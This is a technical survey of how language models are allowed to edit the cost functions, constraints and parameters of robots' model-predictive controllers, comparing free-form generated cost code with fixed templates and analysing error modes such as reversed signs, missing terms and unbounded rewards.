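# Limiting what a language model can change in a robot's optimizing controller

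## How a language model instructs an optimizing controller

An optimizing controller is software that chooses a robot's movements by solving an optimization problem many times a second. It searches over sequences of future commands, predicts where each would take the robot, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost is a number that measures how far a sequence falls short of the designers' goals, such as arriving soon, moving smoothly, and keeping clear of people. Writing and tuning the formula for this cost usually takes an expert. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models for part of this work. A person makes a request in ordinary words, the model changes part of the optimization problem, and the controller solves the new problem from then on.

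A nurse or a warehouse worker can then redirect a robot without changing its code, but a few lines of generated text determine what a heavy machine optimizes for. The harm a wrong answer can cause depends mostly on which parts of the optimization problem the model can change, and designs differ widely on this.

### Model predictive control

Most of this work uses one kind of optimizing controller, model predictive control (MPC). Picture a wheeled robot that delivers medicines in a hospital with a speed limit of 1.0 metre per second. Its state $x$ is its position, heading and speed. Its action $u$ is an acceleration and a turning rate. A prediction model $f$ computes the next state from the current state and action, and the horizon $N$ is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets out the general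 problem, which for this robot comes to roughly this:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x_i,u_i;\psi_j) \;+\; \Phi(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=\hat{x},\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad u_{\min}\le u_i\le u_{\max},\quad v_i\le 1.0,\quad g(x_i)\le 0$$

The top line is the cost function. Each $c_j$ is a cost term, such as the squared difference between the robot's speed and a target speed, where $\psi_j$ is the target and the weight $w_j$ sets how much the term counts. The terminal cost $\Phi$ roughly accounts for what happens after the horizon ends. The conditions below require the plan to start at the latest estimate $\hat{x}$ of the robot's state, follow the prediction model, keep the motors within their range and the speed $v_i$ at or below 1.0, and avoid collisions ($g\le 0$ means the robot is clear of people and walls).

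The controller applies only the first action of the best sequence it finds. It then measures the state again, moves the horizon one step forward and solves the whole problem again. *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a rescue robot, which plans 1.2 seconds ahead in twelve steps and completes each cycle within 100 milliseconds. This constant replanning lets the robot respond to a person who steps into the corridor.

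The conditions in the second line are hard constraints, which every plan the controller accepts must meet, regardless of its cost. The plans that meet them all form the feasible set, and the cost ranks the plans within that set. A soft constraint instead permits a violation of size $s$ and adds a penalty to the cost, which is $\rho_1 s+\tfrac12\rho_2 s^2$ in Lee's version. Another term in the cost can outweigh this penalty if its weight is large enough.

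Even a hard constraint applies only to predicted motion. Lee warns that a feasible plan can still be unsafe when the robot carries it out, because the prediction model or the sensors are inaccurate, or because something happens between two sampled instants. The robot can also reach a state where no permitted action preserves the required clearance. For example, a cart moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time if its clearance boundary is only 0.15 m away. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 2 m/s the same cart needs 1 m.

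### Why the instruction goes through the cost

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) argued against having a language model send motor commands directly, because low-level commands depend on the hardware and rarely appear in the text that models learn from. People tend to ask a robot for outcomes, such as standing up, rather than for specific joint torques. A reward (a cost with the sign reversed) also describes an outcome, so it is a natural way to pass an instruction to a real-time optimizer. Earlier researchers had translated language into rewards, but they needed labelled training data. Using a general-purpose language model removed most of that need.

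Current surveys treat this as one of several options. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that issue action or language commands, models that supply target poses or control programs, and models that define motion constraints and cost functions for a solver. It describes an advantage of using a solver: the robot can react to changes in its surroundings without calling the language model at every step. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sorts by the role of language and places reward design under "language for state evaluation", separate from language that conditions a learned policy or drives high-level planning.

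Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, focus more on safety. They order the model's possible roles from loosest to tightest coupling with the fast control loop: interpreter, supervisor, planner, and a policy that emits actions itself. The guarantees weaken as the coupling tightens. A model that edits an MPC problem counts as a supervisor, fairly near the safe end. But that placement assumes the underlying controller stays sound under whatever parameters the model sends, which depends on what the designer has made editable.

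### What a designer can hand over

The editable set is the list of quantities that the language model may change. Authority is the range of optimization problems that the model can make the controller solve by changing them. A larger editable set does not necessarily give the model more authority. For example, seventeen numbers with narrow bounds give it less authority than a single field in which it can write a program. Authority is a property of the interface, so it does not depend on how capable the model is.

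Nearly every part of the MPC problem can be made editable. In the notation of *Exploiting Hierarchical Controller Structure in Contextual Parameter Learning for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), the prediction model, the running cost, the terminal cost and the set of allowed states all depend on a single parameter vector. Only the input limits do not depend on it.

Cost terms give the language model the most freedom. The navigation system in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) lets the language model write a term that no engineer supplied, such as one that pulls the robot towards the nearest person when the user asks it to follow someone. The system then rebuilds the solver around the new cost but leaves the robot's dynamics and the collision constraints unchanged.

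Changing weights and targets can still have large effects, though it seems safer because the model only adjusts parameters that an engineer has already defined. Lee gives the example of a system $x^+=ax+u$ with $a>1$, which moves away from zero unless the controller acts. If the controller looks one step ahead, with a weight $r$ on effort and a terminal weight $s$ on the size of the next state, the loop is stable only if $s>r(a-1)$. With $a=1.2$ and $r=1$, the deviation shrinks by 40 per cent at every step if $s=1$, but grows by about 9 per cent at every step if $s=0.1$. Either value of $s$ would look ordinary in a model's answer. Something similar holds for larger problems, because a standard stability proof for MPC requires the terminal cost to cover the running cost that follows. If the model raises a running weight alone, the proof may no longer apply.

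Letting a language model change constraint limits is a bigger concession. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (Baumann, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model can adjust the controller's weights, its limits on state and input, and its safety margin at the track boundary for a one-tenth-scale car. Given the instruction "Reverse the car!", the model set both the minimum and the maximum speed to −1 m/s. The edit is sensible, since the car could not have reversed with its minimum speed fixed at zero. But Baumann and colleagues credit the MPC with keeping the car safe by satisfying constraints, and in this case the language model had just written the speed constraints.

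Editing the prediction model is less common and easier to overlook. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a review, describes a study in which a language model served as the prediction model for human–robot interaction, generating possible futures from which the MPC chose. In CoRAL, Qin and colleagues' system for contact-heavy manipulation, a vision-language model supplies initial estimates of physical parameters, and feedback from the interaction corrects them. A wrong estimate does not change the constraints themselves. If the delivery robot's prediction model overstated its braking power, every plan would satisfy the collision constraint, but the robot would still violate it in the corridor.

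The solver also has settings for the horizon length, the time step and the number of iterations. If the horizon is too short, the solver can rate an action favorably even though it leads to a bad outcome later. If the horizon is too long, the solver can miss its deadline, so that the robot acts on an outdated state. Gan and colleagues don't let the language model change the solver or the learned prediction model.

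They are less strict about their protective code. They place a parameter gate, ordinary code that clips proposed values and slows their change, between the language model and the controller. The language model can edit seventeen numbers, including the gate's own cap on the size of a change and its smoothing factor, so one accepted answer could loosen the gate for the next. Other researchers allow changes to the safety filter, a separate component that corrects or blocks unsafe actions after the controller has chosen them. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), software turns spoken-style instructions into specifications for a navigation filter while the robot runs. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model writes barrier functions, the formulas that define which states a safety mechanism treats as safe. Different generated formulas for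 the same lane-keeping requirement produced overlapping trajectories, which suggests that the way the formula is written matters little for that requirement. The comparison did not test what happens when a model misunderstands what safety requires.

### Two timescales

A language model is far too slow to run inside the control loop. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues measured delays of about 3 seconds for new weights and about 7 seconds for a new cost function. Baumann and colleagues measured average delays from 0.75 seconds, for a small compressed model on a desktop graphics card, to 30 seconds, for a larger uncompressed model on the car's own computer. Compressing the larger model cut its delay there to 5.5 seconds. In 5.5 seconds, a controller with a 100-millisecond cycle makes 55 plans, and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s travels 5.5 metres.

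So designers run the model and the controller separately. The model answers occasionally, and the controller keeps the last accepted parameters until the next answer arrives. Du and Chan apply the same rule to failed calls, so if the model times out, the old values stay. This is a sound default when the old values are good, but if an operator is calling the model to undo a bad cost function, a timeout leaves that function in force.

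Gan and colleagues freeze the robot's actuators while a new instruction is being processed, which removes the risk of acting on outdated instructions, at least for a robot that can safely stand still. Once the actuators are released, however, parameters from a bad answer stay in effect until someone gives new guidance. Baumann and colleagues use a separate language-model call to compare about two seconds of driving data with the person's instruction and automatically request a change if they disagree. A compressed model small enough for the car was right 87 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, with the same kind of written hints, was right 92 per cent of the time. Because this monitor checks only whether the driving matches the instruction, a robot that faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction would pass.

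Du and Chan sketch how one might prove that bad answers do only limited damage. They treat the model's answer as the ideal parameters plus an error. If the error is bounded and the controller's output varies smoothly with its parameters, the commands stay close to the ideal ones, and a robust loop absorbs the difference. They call this a design template, not a theorem, and the runaway system above suggests why. There, a wrong weight changes the factor by which the controller multiplies the deviation. The error in the command therefore grows with the deviation, so a bound on the parameters alone does not prove that the damage is limited.

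### The delivery robot in a hurry

A harmful objective is a cost function that leads the robot to cause harm when the controller minimizes it. This can happen even when the controller works correctly, and a better solver only minimizes the harmful function more effectively. Sometimes the language model makes a mistake. When Martinez-Baselga and colleagues asked ten times for a cost function that would maximize the distance to the nearest person, the model once wrote one that minimized it. A user may also ask for harm deliberately. Between these two cases are ambiguous requests, which are probably the most common cause.

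Suppose a nurse tells the delivery robot to hurry. The nurse means that the medicine is urgent, and presumably does not want the robot to brush past patients at twice the speed limit, but the instruction states neither. The designers cannot count on the model to infer them. In simulations by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, telling the robot that it was in a hospital cut its average speed from 2.49 to 1.41 m/s, which would still have exceeded this hospital's limit.

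With free-form cost code, where the model writes the cost as a program, it could respond with a function that rewards speed and omits distance from people. A template, a cost whose form is fixed in advance, would keep the distance term and let the model fill in a higher target speed. A parameter gate would clip a requested target of 2.0 m/s to the highest permitted value and let the target rise only gradually. With a hard speed constraint outside the editable set, the model could set any target speed, but the controller would reject every plan above 1.0 m/s. A pre-execution check, which a generated cost must pass before the controller uses it, could run the new cost in simulation and discard it if the simulated robot came too close to a patient.

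## Letting the model write the cost function as code

Of these interfaces, free-form cost code allows the widest range of changes, because engineers don't have to anticipate each request. *Hey Robot!*, a 2024 navigation system by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, is a well-documented early example. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model far less capable than current ones, but the way it turned a sentence into a new solver still shows how such an interface works.

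### From a request to a new solver

The system divides the work among four "assistants", each with its own prompt. The capability assistant first receives the request and the source code of the current cost function. It decides whether the robot could satisfy the request by minimizing that function or any term in it. If the request is "be faster" and the cost already has a speed term, the weight retrieval assistant returns new target values, plus ratings from 0 to 10 that ordinary code converts into weights. The cost function's code doesn't change. If the request is "follow the closest human" and the robot is currently following a path, the current function isn't enough, so the cost generation assistant writes a new one and the weight retrieval assistant supplies the numbers for it.

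The camera assistant handles requests such as "adapt to the environment". It turns a photograph into a short list of remarks about how to drive in the place shown and passes them to the weight retrieval assistant. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues deliberately kept the camera's output from affecting the code, so a misread photograph can change how the robot drives but not its task.

Only the cost generation assistant can write code. Its prompt lists the variables its code can use: the robot's state, the robot's two inputs (acceleration $a$ and turning rate $\omega$), and parameters such as the goal, the reference path, the target speed and the positions of people. The prompt also fixes the outline of the cost function and provides ready-made terms for staying on a path, reaching a goal, holding a target speed, and limiting acceleration and turning. The model can use one of these terms by naming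 it, which is quicker than writing it out, or write a similar term of its own. It can also define new parameters, such as a safe distance, that later requests can adjust without new code.

The prompt also requires every cost to include the acceleration, turning and speed terms. It instructs the model to penalize the square of a quantity to make it small, and the inverse of the square to make it large. For conditions, the model should use `if_else` from CasADi, a library for building optimization problems. It should also keep every operation smooth and differentiable, because the solver improves a plan by following the slope of the cost and needs a usable slope wherever the plan might go.

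None of the ready-made terms involves people, so the cost for "follow the closest human" starts with a term of the model's own:

$$J = w_h\lVert o_h-p\rVert^2 + w_v(v-v_{\text{ref}})^2 + w_a a^2 + w_\omega\omega^2,$$

where $p$ is the robot's position and $o_h$ is the position of the nearest person, which the code finds with `if_else` comparisons. The first term is smallest when the robot stands exactly where the person is standing. Only the collision constraint, which the model cannot edit, stops the robot short. The same function would be alarming in a controller without that constraint.

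Finally, the system runs the generated Python to build a symbolic formula and compiles the formula into new solver binaries, which the controller calls in every cycle. The controller loads them and continues with the new cost function. The rules about required terms and smoothness appear only in a prompt, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe no program that checks whether the generated code follows them.

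### What the tests measured

The team gave the cost generation assistant six requests, ten times each. A try succeeded if the code ran without errors and fulfilled the request. Four requests scored 1.0 and two scored 0.9. One failure was the function that minimized a distance it should have maximized. In the other, the model wrote the safe distance into the code as a fixed number, so later requests could not adjust it. The capability assistant failed only twice, both times by ordering a new cost function that the robot did not need. The weight retrieval assistant scored lowest on "be smoother", at 0.8. In the failed tries, it raised the smoothness ratings but raised the path-following ratings by more, so the final smoothness weights did not increase.

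These scores measure whether the code runs and fits the request, not whether it is safe. Ten tries is also a small number, and a method that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

A successful function can also contain something odd. For "keep a safe distance", the paper prints a term equal to $(d^2-d_{\text{safe}})^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest person, and applies it only when $d^2>d_{\text{safe}}$. As printed, the term penalizes the robot for being too far away. That is probably a misprint, because the robot did keep its distance in simulation when asked to. But the formula also compares a squared distance with a plain one, which would put the boundary for a 1.5-metre request at $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$ metres. In the simulations, a request for at least 1.5 metres produced a mean minimum distance of 1.16 metres. A soft cost term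 can fall short like this even with correct units, so the result doesn't show whether the function that ran contained the units error.

The navigation tests used a simulated corridor with pedestrians, with ten runs for each of six instructions. There were no collisions in the 60 runs, which the team credits to the collision constraints. The instructions clearly changed the speed, but their effect on distance was less intuitive:

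| Instruction added to "follow the reference path" | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean minimum distance to a person (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 0.22 |
| Drive quickly | 2.56 | 0.19 |
| Drive carefully | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| You are in a factory without humans | 2.55 | 0.33 |
| You are in a hospital | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 | 1.16 |

The robot that drove "carefully" passed closer to people than any other. This is probably because the path-following cost has a term for speed but none for people, so new weights could slow the robot down without making it keep its distance.

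In another test, the team ran "follow the reference path" and "follow the closest human" five times each, and the two requests produced clearly different behaviours. The trajectories also varied between runs of the same request, because the model chose different weights and targets each time. The team then drove a real Turtlebot 2 among four pedestrians while a user kept changing the instructions. They describe this trial as successful but give no counts.

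### A controller that accepts almost any code

Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026), in *CoRAL*, give the model still more room. Their robot arm pushes, flips and picks up objects, and its controller works by sampling. Ten times a second, it makes 256 random variations of its current plan, each 32 steps long, simulates them all and scores them with the generated cost. The new plan is a weighted average of the samples, with weights

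$$w_k \propto \exp(-S_k/\lambda),$$

where $S_k$ is the cost of sample $k$ and the temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favours cheap samples. This method needs no slopes, so the code can contain jumps, thresholds and ordinary `if` statements. The planner's formulation has a cap on commands but no hard constraints on where the arm or the objects may go. Below the planner, a fast joint controller keeps the arm compliant. Almost everything else depends on the cost.

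The prompt gives the model (GPT-4o) the task description, the tracked positions of the objects and estimates of their mass and friction. The model must write a single Python function with numeric weights. The prompt suggests including terms for distance to the goal, contact, alignment, stability, effort and elapsed time where relevant, but doesn't limit the model to these. If the task has several phases, the function must determine how far the task has progressed. A separate prompt requests promising places to touch the object, and the cost then favours moving the gripper towards them.

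In one published example, the robot must push a cutting board until its handle sticks out over the edge of the table, then pick the board up. The cost function combines how far the handle sticks out and how still the board is into a score $r$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the pushing terms by $1-r$ and the grasping terms by $r$, so the goal shifts gradually from pushing to picking up.

After a set number of failed attempts, the system sends the model the failing source code and the positions and costs from the last five steps. The model returns a replacement function with an explanation, and the system installs the function automatically. Another prompt asks for better estimates of mass and friction. When the arm kept failing to flip a box against a wall, the model raised the penalty for a wrong angle and the rewards for contact and lifting. It also made one reward easier to collect by relaxing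 its angle threshold. The system stores functions that worked and can reuse them on similar tasks instead of asking the model for new ones.

Cicek and colleagues ran each of six tasks ten times in simulation. One baseline was Yu and colleagues' 2023 system, in which the model sets the parameters of reward functions that engineers wrote beforehand.

| Source of the cost | Push and pick up board (of 10) | Flip box against wall (of 10) | All six tasks (of 60) |
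|---|---|---|---|
| CoRAL, full system | 5 | 7 | 50 |
| CoRAL without corrections during execution | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Yu and colleagues' system | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| Human expert, one cost per task | 0 | 3 | 41 |
| Human expert, separate cost per phase | 8 | 9 | 57 |

On a real arm, with motion capture supplying the object positions, the full system succeeded in 46 of 60 trials. These are strong results for generated code, but they are weak evidence about free-form code on its own. Without corrections, CoRAL did slightly worse overall than Yu and colleagues' more restricted system. The corrections also include the mass and friction estimates, which alone raised success on the cutting board from 2 to 5 out of 10, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from rewriting the cost function.

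### Faults that code permits

The most troublesome faults leave the program running normally. In *OptiLoop*, Xu, Wang and Dinh (2026) studied such faults outside robotics, in generated programs for decisions such as supply planning. When they validated each program only in isolation, the results matched the correct objective in 66 per cent of cases. A fixed template would rule out most of the faults below.

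The simplest is a reversed sign. Suppose the delivery robot's cost should penalize being near people, and `gap` is the distance in metres to the nearest person:

```python
near = 1 / (gap**2 + 0.1)
cost = w_v*(v - v_ref)**2 - w_p*near    # should be + w_p*near
```

With `w_p = 1`, the last term is about −0.9 at one metre and −10 at zero distance, so the robot lowers its cost by moving closer. *OptArgus* (2026), which catalogues errors in generated optimization models, describes a warehouse program that rewards shortages because one penalty has the wrong sign. It says this kind of error is often harder to detect than a missing term, because someone who checks for the term will find it. In a template, the formula fixes the sign, so the model cannot reverse it as long as the weights must be positive.

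The model can also leave a term out:

```python
goal_term = w_g*norm(p - goal)**2
cost = goal_term + w_v*(v - 1.0)**2     # nothing about people
```

This is a reasonable answer to "take this to ward 4, quickly", but it treats empty and crowded corridors alike until a hard constraint takes effect. In *GeoManip* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a small cost function for each geometric relation that a task needs, such as a knife lying across a carrot. The paper lists missing relations among the causes of failure. In one case, the robot dropped a banana because no relation specified where to grip it, and the model added one after seeing a video of the failure.

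Code can also include a condition but enforce only a small part of it. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026) have a model write constraints for a spacecraft's trajectory. One requirement is that the craft stay behind its target for the first 75 per cent of the flight. The paper's example code loops over those time steps but tests the midpoint every time, so as printed it enforces the requirement at only one instant. This may be an error made in preparing the paper, but a reviewer could easily miss the same error in generated code.

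A cost can also have no lower limit, or jump suddenly:

```python
cost = -w_v*v                       # always lower at higher speed
cost += 50 if gap < 0.5 else 0      # jumps at half a metre
```

The first line always rewards more speed, whereas a target of 0.8 m/s would stop rewarding acceleration beyond that speed. The second adds no penalty at 51 centimetres and the full penalty of 50 at 49. The penalty is flat on either side of the jump, so a solver that follows slopes can't tell which way to move. In CasADi, an ordinary Python `if` on a symbolic quantity would normally fail with an error, but `if_else` would accept the same jump. CoRAL's cutting-board function has both features, since its reward grows with the height of the board without any cap and its penalty switches on when the gripper loses contact. Sampling can handle the jump, but it doesn't correct an uncapped reward that favours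 the wrong behaviour.

The wording of the prompt can reduce this problem. The inverse-square rule in *Hey Robot!* keeps the term between zero and a fixed maximum if the model adds a small constant to the denominator. Tang and colleagues ask for functions that are never negative and equal zero when the relation holds. A small reward can still do damage if the robot can collect it repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes an agent that earned a reward of 0.02 for every step forward in a simple simulated world. It learned to walk in circles and completed its task only about 5 per cent of the time.

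A short test is less likely to reveal a hidden dependence on a variable. CoRAL's cutting-board function looks up whether the gripper is in contact and assumes that it is if the value is missing. A missing value would switch off the penalty for losing contact, with no error message. A similar function for the delivery robot might assume that the nearest person is 10 metres away whenever the people tracker fails, so the robot would behave as if the corridor were empty. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a complete description of the interface eliminated references to undocumented variables, but a documented variable can still have a dangerous default.

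Badly scaled numbers can disrupt the solver even if every term is correct. Cicek and colleagues saw the model set one weight a thousand times higher than another, which left some objectives with almost no effect on the controller. The overall scale also matters. With $\lambda=1$, a sample with cost 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of a sample with cost 2. If the code multiplies all costs by 100, the lower-cost sample gets practically all the weight, and if it divides them by 100, the two count almost equally. CoRAL therefore readjusts $\lambda$ in every planning cycle, which corrects the overall scale but not the ratio between terms. To control the ratios, the team told the model to justify its weights and keep them roughly between 0.1 and 10, but the weights in the published function run from 0.001 to 32. A template with unrestricted weights would have the same problem, so the protection here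 comes from limiting the numbers.

Generated code runs on the robot's computer, and unless something restricts it, it can read files, open network connections, change variables or never finish. *Hey Robot!* has some protection while driving because the compiled solver contains only the resulting formula, but the Python still runs once when the system builds that solver. CoRAL's function receives the whole planning object and calls the physics simulator directly. The controller evaluates 256 samples of 32 steps ten times a second, which means about 82,000 calls to the function per second, so even a minor side effect would accumulate quickly. Neither paper describes running the code in a restricted environment, which would protect the computer but would not stop the robot from minimizing a bad cost function.

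### The case for free-form code

A template can express only what its designer thought of. If the delivery robot's template has no term for following a person, a nurse can't ask it to walk with her to the pharmacy, even if the model interprets the request correctly. Tasks with several phases are even harder to express in a template, because the cost function has to change as the work progresses. In the CoRAL experiments, a human expert wrote a single cost function for each task. The expert's function never got the cutting board off the table, while the model's phased functions did so half the time. An engineer can also read the code after an incident to see the exact objective.

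Some of the failures occur because the prompt contains too little information, and these are easy to fix. Brosius and colleagues tested three requirements 100 times each. A single request to the model succeeded 95 to 98 per cent of the time when the prompt included the mathematical formulation of the problem as well as its code, but only 0 to 5 per cent of the time without the formulation. An expert therefore still has to prepare the problem. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) objects that such systems depend on control engineers and their highly optimized example prompts, and proposes learning from demonstrations instead.

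The case for letting the model write code gets stronger as models improve. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Agentic Robotics* that stronger models control robots better with free-form Python than with templates, while the weakest model they compared did better with templates. The programs in that study were not cost functions, however. The error rates in *Hey Robot!* and CoRAL come from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a more capable model can also write a harmful objective that works if someone asks for one.

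*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author as *Hey Robot!*, describes a narrower design for cars. Engineers write every cost term, and the model chooses only whole-number weights and a reference speed. The user confirms a plain-language description of the change before it takes effect.

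## Letting the model fill in a fixed template

*Language to Rewards*, which Yu and colleagues built around GPT-4 in 2023, is an early template for a language model to fill in. Its test results are now dated, but newer systems still use much the same formula, which determines most of what a template can and cannot prevent.

### The formula

Every reward in the system has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a;\psi_i)\big),\qquad w_i\ge 0,$$

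where $s$ is the state and $a$ the action. The residual $r_i$ measures how far some quantity is from its target $\psi_i$, and equals zero when the quantity is on target. The norm $n_i$ turns the residual into a penalty that is never negative and is smallest when the residual is zero. The weight $w_i$ can't be negative either. To hold the body of a four-legged robot 0.3 metres above the ground, for example, the residual is $h-0.3$, where $h$ is the body's height. With a squared norm and a weight of 1, a robot whose body is at 0.2 metres gets a reward of −0.01, and the best it can ever get is zero.

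Yu and colleagues wrote a short list of residuals for each robot. The list for the four-legged robot covers its body's position, height, tilt, heading and speed, and the position of each foot. The list for a robot arm with a jointed hand has five entries: bring two objects together, move an object to a place, lift it to a height, turn it to an angle, and open or close something such as a drawer or tap. They also chose a default weight for each term so that the terms would have similar magnitudes. The formula would let the model choose any weight, but in the experiments the model set the targets and could change a weight only by setting it to zero, which switches the term off.

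### From a request to a filled-in form

The system calls the language model twice. The "Motion Descriptor" receives the user's request and a plain-English form with lists of choices and blanks for numbers. One line gives the height of the robot's body, which defaults to 0.3 metres, and another is a choice between facing a compass direction and turning at some speed. Optional lines describe what each foot does. The prompt instructs the model to use as few lines as possible and to add none of its own.

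The "Reward Coder" then translates the completed form into calls to a few functions, such as those that set the body's targets and a foot's stepping rhythm. Its prompt forbids new functions and every library except NumPy. When the team left out the intermediate description and asked for an open drawer, the Reward Coder often included a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

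The Reward Coder's answer is still a Python program, though, and the model may not follow the rules in its prompt. The template limits what the model can change only if the receiving software rejects any answer that doesn't fit it. A small parser that accepts only known function names and plain numbers would do this. Running the answer directly as Python would allow the same side effects as free-form code.

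Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for the hand. They generated ten answers per task and ran each answer 50 times. By their count, the system reliably handled 90 per cent of the tasks. A baseline called Code-as-Policies, in which the model writes programs that call fixed skills, handled 50 per cent. For the four-legged robot, those skills were facing a direction, walking, and setting a leg's joint angles. The baseline did well when a task matched a skill or an example in the prompt and usually failed otherwise.

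So a short list of cost terms, freely combined, covered more tasks than a short list of skills. This is a good reason to give the model a cost to fill in, but it doesn't show that templates work better than free-form cost code, which this experiment did not include.

### What the form guarantees

Weights and norms can't be negative, so the cost, which is $-R$, can't fall below zero. This rules out a fault of free-form costs, where the cost keeps falling as the robot goes faster. The model also can't reverse a term by giving it a negative weight. If the software enforces the list of terms, the model can't add one that the engineers have never seen.

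The guarantee about direction depends on the engineers' list as well as on the formula. *REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds a function that rewards the robot for moving two objects apart, with a default distance of 0.5. The term still has a floor if the code treats that number as a distance to reach, but the reward grows without limit if the code just reverses the sign of the usual penalty. The printed prompt doesn't help the model use the function correctly, because the description under the function is about an object's orientation and was apparently copied from another function.

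The formula also doesn't prevent the model from leaving a term out. A model that can switch terms off can produce a cost function with no terms about people, just as a model that writes code can.

The larger gap is in the targets the model can set. Suppose the delivery robot's template has a term for $d$, the distance to the nearest person, with the residual $d-\psi$. If the model fills in $\psi=0$, the answer has the right type, a known term and a positive weight, but the robot lowers its cost by driving at the person. Even a sensible target such as $\psi=1.5$ has an odd effect with this residual, because a robot 4 metres from the nearest person is penalized for being too far away.

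Engineers can avoid both problems by penalizing only a shortfall, with the residual $\max(0,\psi-d)$:

| Target the model fills in | Residual $d-\psi$ | Residual $\max(0,\psi-d)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Keeps the robot near 1.5 m, and draws it closer from farther away | Pushes the robot away inside 1.5 m and has no effect beyond |
| 0 m | Draws the robot onto the person | Has no effect anywhere |

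With the one-sided residual, a target that is too small can at worst remove the protection; it doesn't make the robot pursue anything. The designer chooses the form of the residual once, before the model is involved, and that choice probably matters more than any instruction in the prompt.

The template can also let through a target with a reversed sign, since 0.5 m/s and −0.5 m/s are both valid entries for a target speed. In one of Yu and colleagues' demonstrations, a moonwalk on two legs, the user had to explain that the robot should walk backward while its feet swing as if it were going forward, and asked the model to correct its answer.

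Terms that each pull towards a reasonable target can still add up to a bad plan. Suppose a person is standing on the delivery robot's path, and let $y$ be how far the robot swerves, which is also its distance from the person as it passes. A path term costs $w_p y^2$, and a distance term with a target of 1.5 metres costs $w_d(1.5-y)^2$. Their sum is smallest at

$$y = 1.5\,\frac{w_d}{w_p+w_d}.$$

Equal weights give a gap of 0.75 metres, half the target. If the path weight is nine times the distance weight, the gap is 0.15 metres. No single entry is wrong, so checking each term separately would find no error.

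The template also doesn't supply terms that its designers forgot. In simulation, Yu and colleagues' controller produced movements too violent for real hardware, so they added a term that penalizes fast motion for the real arm. Skreta and colleagues had the same experience in their laboratory and also added safety terms.

### Longer tasks and longer lists

*Language to Rewards* gives the robot one set of targets at a time and, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged, does not support rewards that change over time. Later systems added more structure around the template.

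Skreta and colleagues kept the two-call translator and added a language-model planner above it. The planner splits a goal, such as finding an apple, into subtasks, and the translator writes rewards for each one. If a subtask fails, a vision-language model answers questions about the scene, such as whether a kettle is blocking the microwave door, and the planner tries again. Another language-model call, the verifier, removes rewards that match no step in the plan. In eight simulated tasks with ten runs each, the full system succeeded in 86 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for *Language to Rewards*. The success rate fell to about 67 per cent without the verifier and to 32.5 per cent without replanning.

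The tasks required several steps, which the older system was never designed for, so the gap is weak evidence about the template itself. One failure is more informative. The robot had to remove a bar that ran through a cabinet's handles and kept the doors shut. The model correctly wrote one reward for moving the hand to the bar and another for moving the bar away, but it used the first to decide when the subtask was finished, so the controller stopped as soon as the hand arrived. The verifier also has a safety drawback, because it looks for steps that the task doesn't need. A term that keeps the arm away from a bystander doesn't help put an apple in a bowl, so a verifier of this kind might well delete it.

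*Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) may have the most developed template so far, designed for a robot arm. A vision-language model (GPT-5.6) writes a "program" in JSON, a plain data format, so there is no generated code to run. The program is a list of stages, each of which names cost terms from a library of twelve, gives their targets and weights, and sets thresholds that determine when the stage is complete. The library includes terms for distances and angles, and for holding an object, letting go of it, and pushing one object with another.

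The library fixes the shape of each penalty too. While a stage is running, a residual $r$ with scale $s$ costs

$$\sqrt{1+(r/s)^2}-1.$$

This penalty grows quadratically near the target and linearly far from it. At a distance of ten times the scale, it is about 9, whereas a squared penalty would be 100. A single target set much too far away is therefore less likely to outweigh the other terms.

Outside the program, engineers add penalties to every stage for jerky commands, fast joint motion, strong contact forces, and movement of objects that should stay still. The model can't delete these penalties, but it can influence the last one because it lists the objects to be moved in each stage. If it lists a glass by mistake, that penalty won't apply to the glass.

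Lu and colleagues tested four tabletop tasks in simulation, ten times each. The table gives the success rate of the model's programs before any feedback from a failed run. "Self-review" means the model checked its own draft once.

| | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Without self-review | 20% | 50% |
| With self-review | 35% | 65% |

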